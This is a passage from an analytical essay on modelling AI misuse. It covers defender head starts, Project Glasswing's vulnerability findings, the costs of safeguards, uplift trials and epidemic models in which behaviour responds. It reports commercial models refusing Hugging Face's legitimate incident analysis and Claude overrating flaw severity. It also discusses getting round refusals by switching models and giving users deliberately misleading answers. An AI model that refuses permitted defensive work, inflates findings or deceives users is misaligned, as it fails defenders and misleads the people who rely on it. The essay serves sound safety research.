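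In one example, defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries take three months (λS = 4), and the developer waits a year before release. The fraction is 0.5/4.5, or 11.1%, and the second part is 0.989, so the chance of success is 11%. Postponing the release forever would add only a tenth of a percentage point, because one side or the other has almost always finished within the year.

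The chance of success depends on all three quantities:

| Average time defenders need | Average time adversaries need | Release after 3 months | Release after 1 year | No release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 8% | 11% | 11% |
| 5 months | 3 months | 31% | 38% | 38% |
| 2 years | 13 months | 10% | 26% | 34% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 42% | 70% | 72% |

A longer head start achieves little when adversaries are fast, and money is better spent helping defenders work faster. If adversaries are slow, waiting a year instead of three months makes a big difference. None of these rates is based on measurement, and Commey writes that existing evidence does not settle the values of λS and λD.

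The formula also treats defence as a single event. In practice, hundreds of organisations each have to fix their own systems, and a large bank may finish years before a small clinic.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations this kind of head start through Project Glasswing. It withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long. By May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws.

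Organisations that could fix their own code often did so quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

Progress has been slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. The figures for May come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and those for November from the public dashboard of Anthropic (2026):

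| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws still without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled because Anthropic reported more than six flaws for every one that maintainers fixed. Anthropic also had tens of thousands of possible flaws that no outside expert had checked. People still had to spend time confirming and fixing flaws, even though finding them had become easy. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

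These figures leave out some patches that maintainers released without an announcement. They also overstate protection, because a patch protects only people who have installed it. A published patch can also help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw in the old version.

By November, seven months had passed since the launch, about as long as open-weight models lag behind in cybersecurity. If that lag applies to finding these flaws, attackers were getting a substitute for the restricted model while about seven-eighths of the reported flaws still had no known patch. Defenders had fixed hundreds of flaws in open-source software and many more in companies' own code. A forecast would have needed to count those repairs, but it would have been much too optimistic if it assumed that every flaw found was fixed.

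Critics doubt that the head start helped defenders much. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could already have found the same flaws with those models.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. Attackers may have had little use for the flaws, or maintainers may have fixed them in time, in which case the low number is a success for Glasswing.

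Claude also seems to overrate how serious the flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for flaws that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

VulnCheck also found that the number of flaws marked as duplicates in Anthropic's records rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. Much of the rise may come from a change in record-keeping. But if other researchers independently found many of the same flaws, attackers could probably find them too, which would make every month of delay in fixing them more dangerous.

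Developers have also made this kind of access more permanent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan to limit dangerous capabilities to vetted users and use AI to patch important systems quickly. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* that Anthropic merged Glasswing and its Cyber Verification Program for vetted security professionals into three levels of access in October.

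Giving more defenders access protects more systems, but it also creates more ways for access to leak. Suppose each organisation has a 0.2% chance per year of letting a criminal use its account. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 50 organisations and 33% with 200. Commey's formula leaves out these leaks, so it overstates how much a large programme helps. Criminals already advertise accounts meant for defenders, though some of the offers are probably fake.

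### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and are keeping their methods secret. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

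Both companies had planned to move their systems to these standards several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the country's most sensitive systems to move faster. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that agencies in Britain and Australia, along with eight technology companies, also called for faster adoption.

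Defenders can therefore speed up a great deal when they learn of a threat. Suppose "several years" meant three on average, the new plans mean six months, and adversaries need 13 months to find and exploit the weaknesses. With no planned release, the chance that a company finishes first is μ ÷ (μ + λS), which is 27% under the old plans and 68% under the new ones. If the companies keep to their new schedule, a forecaster who treated the old plans as fixed would have greatly overstated the risk.

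The announcement may also encourage adversaries, who now know there is something to find, so it can endanger organisations that cannot respond quickly even as it protects those that can. If adversaries' average time falls from 13 months to six, a company that takes six months has a 50% chance of finishing first. That is lower than the 68% it would have if adversaries still averaged 13 months, but much higher than the 26% it had under its old plans. A hospital that still needs three years sees its chance fall from 26% to 14%.

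Keeping the methods secret should limit how much adversaries learn. But the two companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that others could make similar ones. The evidence would be stronger if both had found the same weaknesses, but this is unclear from the statement.

Moving to new standards also cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. The National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). They can store these and read them once they can break the encryption.

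Suppose a company sends 100 sensitive messages a month, and each has to stay secret for five years. An adversary records them all and will be able to break the old encryption in three years. If the company waits until then to switch, the adversary will be able to read 6,000 messages that still need to be secret, 3,600 from the next three years and 2,400 from the past two. If it switches in six months, the adversary will be able to read 3,000, including the same 2,400 old ones. Switching early protects five-sixths of the messages sent over the next three years, but only half of the total.

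### What defence costs ordinary users

When attackers are rare, even an accurate safeguard flags mostly innocent people. Suppose a million people use an AI model and 100 of them are planning attacks. A monitoring system that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users. If 5% of those innocent users get annoyed and switch to an open-weight model, the developer loses about 500 of them, more than five times the number of attackers it caught.

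Safeguards sometimes obstruct defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's computer systems. The company's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey, who describes the case, points out that this also kept sensitive records inside the company.

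When the model refused, the team switched to another one, as some criminals do. One case cannot show how often defenders have to do this. If they do it often, a developer that counts every refused hacking request as harm prevented will be counting some refusals that caused harm.

Commey's model includes this cost. Safeguards on a released model deter a share δ of opportunistic misuse, but they also make defensive work less effective by a share f. Leaving aside other costs and benefits, they are worthwhile when:

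δ × harm from opportunists > f × harm that defenders prevent

With Commey's illustrative values, δ is 62% and f is 13%. If opportunists would cause £20 million of harm a year and defenders would prevent £100 million, the safeguards prevent £12.4 million of harm but stop defenders from preventing £13 million, so they do slightly more harm than good. If opportunists would instead cause £40 million, the safeguards prevent £24.8 million and are clearly worthwhile.

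Identity checks can reduce how much access restrictions hinder defenders. Suppose 1,000 security professionals and 50 attackers ask a model for help with hacking, and the developer offers fuller access to anyone who proves who they are and what they do. Of the professionals, 700 accept, 200 keep using the restricted version, and 100 leave because they dislike handing over documents or cannot show an employer's letter. If no attacker passes the check, attackers make up 20% of the unverified users who ask for such help, up from 5% before the check. The developer can therefore investigate those users more closely with fewer false alarms. But 300 defenders still work with a restricted or weaker model, and they may include many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

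False alarms can also slow down the people who fix flaws. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic, but most of its reports go to maintainers without that review. VulnCheck looked at 34 published reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The maintainers rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. A volunteer who has time to examine ten reports a week will find about nine real flaws if 94% of the reports are correct, but only two or three at curl's confirmation rate so far. She may also start to skim the reports and miss a serious flaw.

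Academic publishing has similar problems with AI-written papers and reviews. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records and concludes that safeguards shift work and errors between people, for instance when a detector wrongly flags an honest author or a new rule gives reviewers more to check. It found much less direct evidence of how people change their behaviour after a new rule takes effect.

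AI developers could collect such evidence about their own safeguards. They could contact a random sample of users whose requests they refused, offer them a quick identity check, and ask those who passed what they did after the refusal. Most attackers would not reply, but the answers would show how many defenders lost time, changed models or gave up.

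## Uplift experiments and the behaviour they rule out

A randomised uplift trial directly measures how well people do with and without AI, whereas a survey of refused users depends on their memory and honesty. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group with AI or a control group without it, so the groups should be alike on average in talent, patience and everything else. If one group then does much better, AI is the likely reason.

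Researchers report the result in different ways. Suppose 10% of the control group and 20% of the AI group succeed. The difference is 10 percentage points, and the ratio of success rates is 2. The odds of success, meaning successes per failure, are 1 to 9 without AI and 1 to 4 with it, so the odds ratio is 2.25. When AI helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the ratio of success rates.

The comparison also requires that participants do not affect one another. If someone with AI passes a good tip to someone without it, both may succeed, and the trial will find no uplift even though AI helped both. Researchers therefore keep the groups apart. But offenders do share tips, so this separation excludes behaviour that a threat model needs to include.

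Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviews revealed that long, realistic trials give participants more chances to share advice or break the rules, while short, tightly controlled ones may not resemble how people really use AI.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use AI. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received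 goals but no instructions.

The main test was whether someone completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible both with AI lowering the success rate and with AI more than doubling it.

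Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, about 40% with AI and 19% without. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, meaning a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group did best at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the control group, and they finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. For novices who used those models under those conditions, the benefit was most likely modest and is unlikely to have been very large.

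Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any AI safety evaluation what the researchers measured and which claims this supports. Active Site measured what people achieved under a set of rules, and an offender would not have to follow them:

| Rule | What an offender could do | Likely effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone, without messaging anyone or posting on forums | Ask a friend, a forum or a hired expert | Unclear |
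| Study only during sessions | Study every evening, for years if necessary | Unclear |
| Use AI models from three companies only | Add specialised or open-weight models | Too low for AI as a whole |
| Use models with their safety classifiers (filters for dangerous content) switched off | Meet a refusal, then persist, switch or give up | Too high for a protected model |
| Use a laboratory and materials that the researchers supply | Have to find and pay for them | Unclear |

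The ban on outside help could bias the result in either direction. Only the AI group could ask questions, so letting everyone consult a human expert might have narrowed the gap between the groups. It might also have widened the gap, if AI helped novices explain their problem well enough for the expert to solve it.

A longer trial could also favour either group. AI seems to have sped up growing cells, so more of the control group might have caught up with extra time. But people in the AI group had also got further on tasks they did not finish, and some of them might have succeeded with another month.

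The AI group could switch among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, or use several at once. This design is more realistic than a trial of one model, but it compares access to all three companies' models with access to none, so it cannot show how much any one developer's models add to the risk.

The experiment also cannot show what people do after a safeguard stops them, because the classifiers were off. Hong and colleagues' estimate is closer to the uplift from unprotected models, but they warn against using it as a worst case because people may get better at using AI and others may build tools that make AI easier to use.

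The trial limited how far participants could act on what they learned. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less helpful than they had first thought, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Outside a trial, some people in the AI group might have stopped using the models, and some in the control group would have sought them out. If people who have not tried AI overrate it, more novices could turn to it than its performance would justify.

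Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, that participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model explain what went wrong. However, Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone may not be enough.

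### Why novices gained more on a computer

A study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had a much more striking result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did longer programming tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI.

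Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, a figure that is an odds ratio with a range from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. Active Site's pooled figure of 1.4 is a plain ratio, so the fair comparison is with 3.4, which is still much larger.

Part of the explanation is that a novice can copy a model's answer to a written question but still has to do laboratory work by hand. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because video shows physical technique better than text does. The control group therefore already had a good substitute for some of the help AI could offer.

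In one of the computer tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the scientific paper that the task was based on, and the advantage of having AI disappeared. The control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The comparison is flawed because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and models sometimes refused to help. Even so, an offender who already has the right document may gain much less from AI than one who has to find it.

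AI may also bring less skilled people into the later stages of a project, in which case a large uplift in planning can produce only a small uplift in the laboratory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 people in a control group plan an experiment correctly, and six of those 20 (30%) then succeed in the laboratory. With AI, 60 of 100 plan correctly. If the extra 40 were equally good at laboratory work, 18 people would succeed, three times as many as in the control group. But people who needed AI to make a plan may be worse at carrying it out. If only 5% of the extra 40 succeed, the total is eight, or 1.3 times as many.

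Lack of practical skill does not explain all of Active Site's result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at a task that began with planning on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to have failed at the practical work.

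But many of the 56 had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had had a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded. That is probably an overestimate, because the 29 may have been more capable than the rest. Still, bad advice from the models was clearly part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also give better answers to badly written questions, so a novice now needs less skill to get good advice.

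A new trial could therefore find more uplift even if people behaved as they did in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still relies on these two studies for its evidence on novices, although both tested models from 2025. The review suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

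### When people hold the model back

In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, models working alone often beat novices who were using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

Novices may have trusted the models too little. About 83% of those who had AI tried to check its answers, and people who deferred to it more tended to do better. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time and a novice is right 10% of the time on her own. If she follows the model on a random half of the questions, she scores 30%. If she learns to follow it every time, she scores 50%, and her uplift doubles from 20 percentage points to 40 with the same model.

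The study therefore measured uplift for people who were still learning how far to trust AI. For tasks that a model can do alone, its score without a human may be a better guide to what an offender could achieve after learning to delegate. Deferring to the model in a laboratory would be dangerous if its plan was wrong, and the plan was wrong for many people in Active Site's trial.

Safeguards stayed on in this study, and about 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards barely hindered the novices. But participants could use several companies' models, so anyone whom one model refused could try another. The finding is evidence about a group of models that people can easily switch between, and it does not show that each company's safeguards were weak.

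Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a plausible but wrong answer may obstruct a dangerous user more than an open refusal, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. The study did not compare people given refusals with people given misleading answers. Misleading answers could also harm an honest researcher whom the model mistakes for an attacker.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

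A trial can also go wrong because AI has already changed the people who would take part. METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In August 2025, it began a second experiment with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

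METR (2026) reports that more programmers than before declined to take part in its experiment because they would have to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided listing tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours alone. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the rules.

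AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the original programmers (with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks missing from the experiment are those for which AI helps most.

An invented example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, so the average saving is 23%. If the programmer keeps 30 of those 40 tasks out of the experiment, the remaining 70 can still be randomised fairly, but the average saving on them is only about 11%.

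Some participants also left tasks unfinished when they were assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people mainly abandon long tasks, the measured time for work without AI will be too short, and the experiment will understate how much AI helps.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data to see how much this might matter. AI saved 6% of programmers' time on average, but 12% on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour. A rough adjustment for the missing people and tasks gave about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large effect, and nobody can fully correct for tasks the researchers never saw.

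METR proposed six remedies. Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, could persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop them from holding any back, but some programmers said that AI had changed which tasks they attempted, and a fixed list would hide that. Assigning each programmer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would also reduce the problem of missing tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part. METR also proposed observing how programmers use AI in practice, surveying them, and testing AI agents working alone.

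In May, METR (2026) published a survey that asked how much AI had increased the speed and value of people's work around March 2026. METR considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence, but flawed because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Records of ordinary use cover many more people and tasks, but people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. Random assignment is meant to solve this problem.

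Researchers who study misuse may have the same trouble finding a control group. The volunteers most likely to refuse to work without AI are those who rely on it, and they may also be the ones who could do the most with it. Those who do join a control group may have become worse at working unaided since they started using AI. If so, measured uplift would be higher than it would have been with the same kind of people in 2021, before they used AI.

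### How volunteers differ from offenders

Researchers cannot recruit people who are planning an attack, so they study students, professionals or other volunteers. Paying volunteers changes how long they keep attending. Active Site paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and 128 of the 153 participants came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Someone acting alone might stop after the first failed experiment, while a committed offender might continue for years.

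AI could affect how long people persist. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, novices' responses showed more confidence when they had AI, but also more frustration. An offender might keep going out of confidence or quit out of frustration. Paying participants by the hour hides both effects, because it gives them a reason to stay either way.

Paying volunteers for success would give them more of an offender's motivation, but Paskov and colleagues point out that it would also tempt the control group to use AI secretly. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people who answered their written questions by the hour, with no reward for good answers, so these participants had little reason to cheat but also less reason to try hard.

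Offenders can choose what to attempt, but a trial can usually test only a few routes. Suppose there are five ways to cause some harm, each with a 2% chance of success, and AI raises one of them to 12% without affecting the others. A trial of any of the other four would show no uplift. An offender who picks a route at random gains two percentage points on average, but one who can identify the best route gains ten. A model that is good at comparing plans could therefore be dangerous even if it gives little help with most of them.

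Volunteers also have less time to learn. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Active Site gave all participants four hours of training in using AI before the trial and barred them from studying the tasks outside the sessions.

### Designs that let people adapt

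Some of these limits are easy to relax. Researchers could pay volunteers for a minimum period, offer a prize for success, and let them decide when to stop. The experiment would then measure how much time people put in, which the safety case by Clymer and colleagues takes as given. To discourage cheating, researchers could block AI on the control group's devices. They could also let anyone who had used AI anyway admit it afterwards without losing pay.

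Letting participants choose their tools would show whether they switch after a refusal. Researchers could give everyone access to open-weight models, then randomly assign people to also get a developer's model with safeguards, the same model without them, or neither. Suppose 6% succeed with only the open-weight models, 7% when they also have the model with safeguards, and 12% when they also have the one without. The developer's model then adds one percentage point with its safeguards and six without them. A trial whose control group had only the internet would probably have overstated both figures.

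If researchers assigned AI to whole teams rather than to individuals, teammates could help one another without spoiling the comparison. To study how people choose partners, researchers could instead create separate online communities, give AI to half of them, and let members form their own teams. This would show whether AI made people less interested in finding an accomplice, but it would reduce the experiment's statistical power. With 150 volunteers in ten communities of 15, the researchers would be comparing five communities with five others, and one unusually able community could change the result.

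Repeated rounds could separate people's learning from improvements in the models. Suppose 10% of new volunteers succeed with this year's model. Next year, with a newer model, 20% of a fresh group and 30% of the original volunteers succeed. The better model accounts for ten points of the increase and experience for the other ten, provided the two groups are otherwise alike, which they might not be if only the keenest volunteers came back. Researchers would also have to retest some people on the old model, because experience might matter more with one model than with another. Developers would therefore need to keep the old version available and unchanged.

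Righetti recommends large trials about twice a year, or a continuous one that recruits new people as new models appear. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four leading models while it was running. Adding another model to such a trial is fairly cheap, because most of the cost is fixed. He also wants trials in which AI helps teams of experts, though it is harder to recruit experts and to judge whether they have succeeded at something new.

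Hacking competitions offer a more natural setting, because contestants already want to win. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live 24-hour contest in which participants used an AI assistant. The researchers recorded every exchange with it and ran AI agents on the same challenges to compare people using AI with agents working alone. To measure uplift, they would also have needed to choose at random which contestants got the assistant.

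A competition could show whether AI attracts more people to attempt a task, which an ordinary trial cannot do because everyone in it has already agreed to take part. Suppose organisers invite 1,000 people to attempt a difficult challenge for a prize, and offer a randomly chosen half of them an AI assistant. In the group offered AI, 40 people enter and four succeed, compared with 20 entrants and one success in the other group. The success rate among entrants doubles from 5% to 10%, but the number of successes among everyone invited quadruples because the offer of AI also doubled the number of entrants. Entering a legal contest is very different from deciding to commit a crime, so the result could only hint at how offenders would respond.

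Developers could learn about real offenders from their own product launches. One researcher in Paskov and colleagues' study pointed out that companies often release a product in stages because they cannot supply everyone at once. If capacity or geography, rather than anything about the users, determines who gets access first, researchers can compare those who have the product with those still waiting. They could, for example, compare fraud reports in regions with early and late access. Criminals could spoil the comparison by buying accounts in the early-access regions, so researchers would need to track that trade.

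## Models in which behaviour responds, and when a fixed one will do

A threat model can include a rule for how people respond, which lets the modeller calculate the consequences. Epidemiologists have done this for people who stay at home when a disease spreads, and security analysts for attackers who choose a target after looking at its defences. In both fields, a model that holds behaviour fixed can be badly wrong, but choosing a better rule is hard.

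### Epidemics in which people keep their distance

The standard epidemic model divides a population into people who can still catch a disease, people who have it and people who have recovered. Its central quantity is the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people an infected person infects when nobody is immune. In the simplest version, people meet as many others at the height of the epidemic as they did before it began.

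In 2011 the economist Eli Fenichel and colleagues proposed a model in which people weigh the benefits of contact against the risk of infection. *Heterogeneous adaptive behavioral responses may increase epidemic burden* (Espinoza, Swarup and colleagues, 2022) extends this approach. On each simulated day, people see how common the disease is, assume it will stay that common for some time, and choose the number of contacts that gives them the best expected result. Their choices affect how the disease spreads, which affects their choices the next day.

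Arthur, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *Age-differentiated incentives for adaptive behavior during epidemics produce oscillatory and chaotic dynamics*, use a simpler version in which people consider only the current risk. Leaving out a constant, a person who makes c contacts a day gets:

Payoff = −a(c − n)² − L × chance of infection

Here n is the number of contacts the person would choose if there were no disease, a is how much they dislike departing from it, and L is how bad it would be to catch the disease. Suppose a share I of the population has the disease, and each contact with an infected person passes it on with probability b. The chance of infection is then roughly b × I × c, and the best choice is:

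c = n − (L × b ÷ 2a) × I

If someone normally meets ten people a day and the term in brackets is 200, they will meet eight when 1% of the population has the disease and four when 3% has it, even without an order to stay at home.

A worked example shows how much this can matter. Suppose R0 is 3, and people cut their contacts to 1/(1 + 50I) of the normal level. *Network Behavioral-Feedback SIR Epidemic Model* (2025) traces this kind of model to Capasso and Serio, who in 1978 let the infection rate fall as the infected share of the population rose. If S is the share of people who can still catch the disease, then:

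Number infected by each infected person = 3 × S ÷ (1 + 50I)

Infections peak when this number falls to 1, so at the peak 3S = 1 + 50I. Since S cannot be more than 1, I cannot be more than 2/50, or 4%. Solving the equations in full gives a peak of 3.1%. With fixed contacts, infections stop rising only when two-thirds of the population has caught the disease, and the peak is 1 − (1 + ln 3)/3, or 30%.

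| | Fixed contacts | Contacts fall as infections rise |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people infected at the peak | 30% | 3.1% |
| Share who catch the disease in the end | 94% | 69% |

The fixed model forecasts a peak almost ten times too high, which would badly mislead someone deciding how many hospital beds to prepare. It overestimates total infections by only about a third. The totals are closer because people relax as infections fall, and in this example the disease can spread again whenever more than a third of the population can still catch it. Caution therefore delays infections more than it prevents them. If the disease lasts a week and no more than 3.1% of people have it at once, it takes at least 22 weeks for 69% to catch it.

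### What the fitted numbers mean

Letting behaviour respond also changes how we should interpret estimates from data. Suppose a modeller assumes fixed contacts and estimates R0 when 1% of the population has the disease. Each infected person is then infecting about two others (3 ÷ 1.5), so she puts R0 at 2 instead of 3. Despite this underestimate, her model overestimates the epidemic's size, predicting that 80% of people will eventually catch the disease when the true figure is 69%.

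*The Paradox of Neglecting Changes in Behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) found this pair of errors in real data. It fitted four models to COVID-19 deaths in 20 American locations from March to July 2020. One had a constant transmission rate, and in the other three transmission fell as deaths rose. The constant model gave a lower R0 than the others in all 20 places, yet it predicted more infections in total. The other three fitted the deaths better in at least 18 places. Artificial epidemics with known parameters produced the same errors, so poor data cannot be the whole explanation.

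An estimated transmission rate therefore partly reflects how careful people were when the modeller measured it. The Lucas critique applies here too, as it does to a success rate measured among AI users who had no reason to hide.

Even models that include behaviour can give different estimates of R0. Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, fitted three such models to the first wave of deaths in nine places. One used mobile phone data on people's movements, another moved people into a cautious group as deaths rose, and the third reduced transmission directly in response to deaths. For London, their central estimates of R0 ranged only from 2.4 to 2.8. For Santiago de Chile, the estimate was 4.2 from the model with phone data and below 1.9 from the other two. A health official who treated any one of these estimates as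 a property of the virus could be badly wrong.

### Whether models with behaviour forecast better

*Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* found that some early models, including one from Imperial College London, substantially overestimated transmission even within the first four weeks of a forecast. The likely reason is that people and governments reacted as conditions got worse. But many of the models in that comparison were unbiased or predicted too few deaths.

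Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, made a more direct test. They built a deliberately simple model in which transmission falls as recent deaths rise:

Transmission rate = β × w ÷ (1 + αf)^γ

Here β is the rate without precautions, w is the effect of the weather, and f is the recent death rate as people perceive it. The numbers α and γ determine how strongly people react. Rahmandad and colleagues compared the model's forecasts with those of 61 models that research groups had submitted to a US government collection between April 2020 and March 2021. Their model was about as accurate as the best of the 61, even for deaths many weeks ahead. When they removed only the response to deaths, their model did worse than most of the 61.

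This is good evidence that the forecasts improved because the model let behaviour respond. However, Rahmandad and colleagues designed their model after the event, and they acknowledge that hindsight probably helped. The test also ends before mass vaccination and the Delta variant, which changed the course of the pandemic.

In the same comparison, a forecast that just repeated the latest number of deaths beat many of the 61 models. Rahmandad and colleagues explain that people take more care as deaths rise and less as deaths fall, which tends to bring the number of people each infected person infects back to about one and so keeps deaths roughly level. Assuming a constant outcome can therefore work better than assuming constant behaviour. Similarly, if banks tighten their checks whenever fraud losses rise, last year's losses may be a better forecast than a detailed model that combines a growing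 number of scammers with an unchanging success rate.

Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, found that the benefit of modelling behaviour depends on the place. Their model uses data on hospital patients to estimate people's incentives to keep their distance from others, then forecasts infections 60 and 90 days ahead. Its typical errors were 31% to 56% smaller than those of a standard model in Texas, Arizona and California. In Colorado the two models were about equally accurate, and the standard one was slightly better at 90 days. The usual seasonal pattern was enough to produce a new wave there, so the standard model forecast the main change correctly without accounting for behaviour.

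The comparison also somewhat favoured the model with behaviour. Hong, Das and colleagues fitted four incentive parameters to each state's own data, but took the standard model's transmission rates from earlier research. A standard model with rates fitted to the same data might have done better.

When Gozzi and colleagues used their three models to forecast deaths over the next four weeks, none was best everywhere. The model with the cautious group had the best overall score, with errors typically 36% smaller than those of a forecast that repeated the latest figure. The model with phone data was close behind at 33%. It had the most information about past behaviour, but without data on future movements, Gozzi and colleagues had to assume that people would keep moving as they had most recently.

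Epidemiologists could make these comparisons because officials counted deaths every week in hundreds of places. Even so, a 2024 review of COVID-19 models with responsive behaviour, cited by Hong, Das and colleagues, found that only 25% of studies compared forecasts with what happened. Nobody has comparable counts of attempts to misuse AI, so a model of how misusers respond would be much harder to check.

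### An attacker who chooses

People in an epidemic mostly respond to the average risk around them, but an attacker can look for the weakest point in a defence. This difference matters more when a government or company is deciding what to protect.

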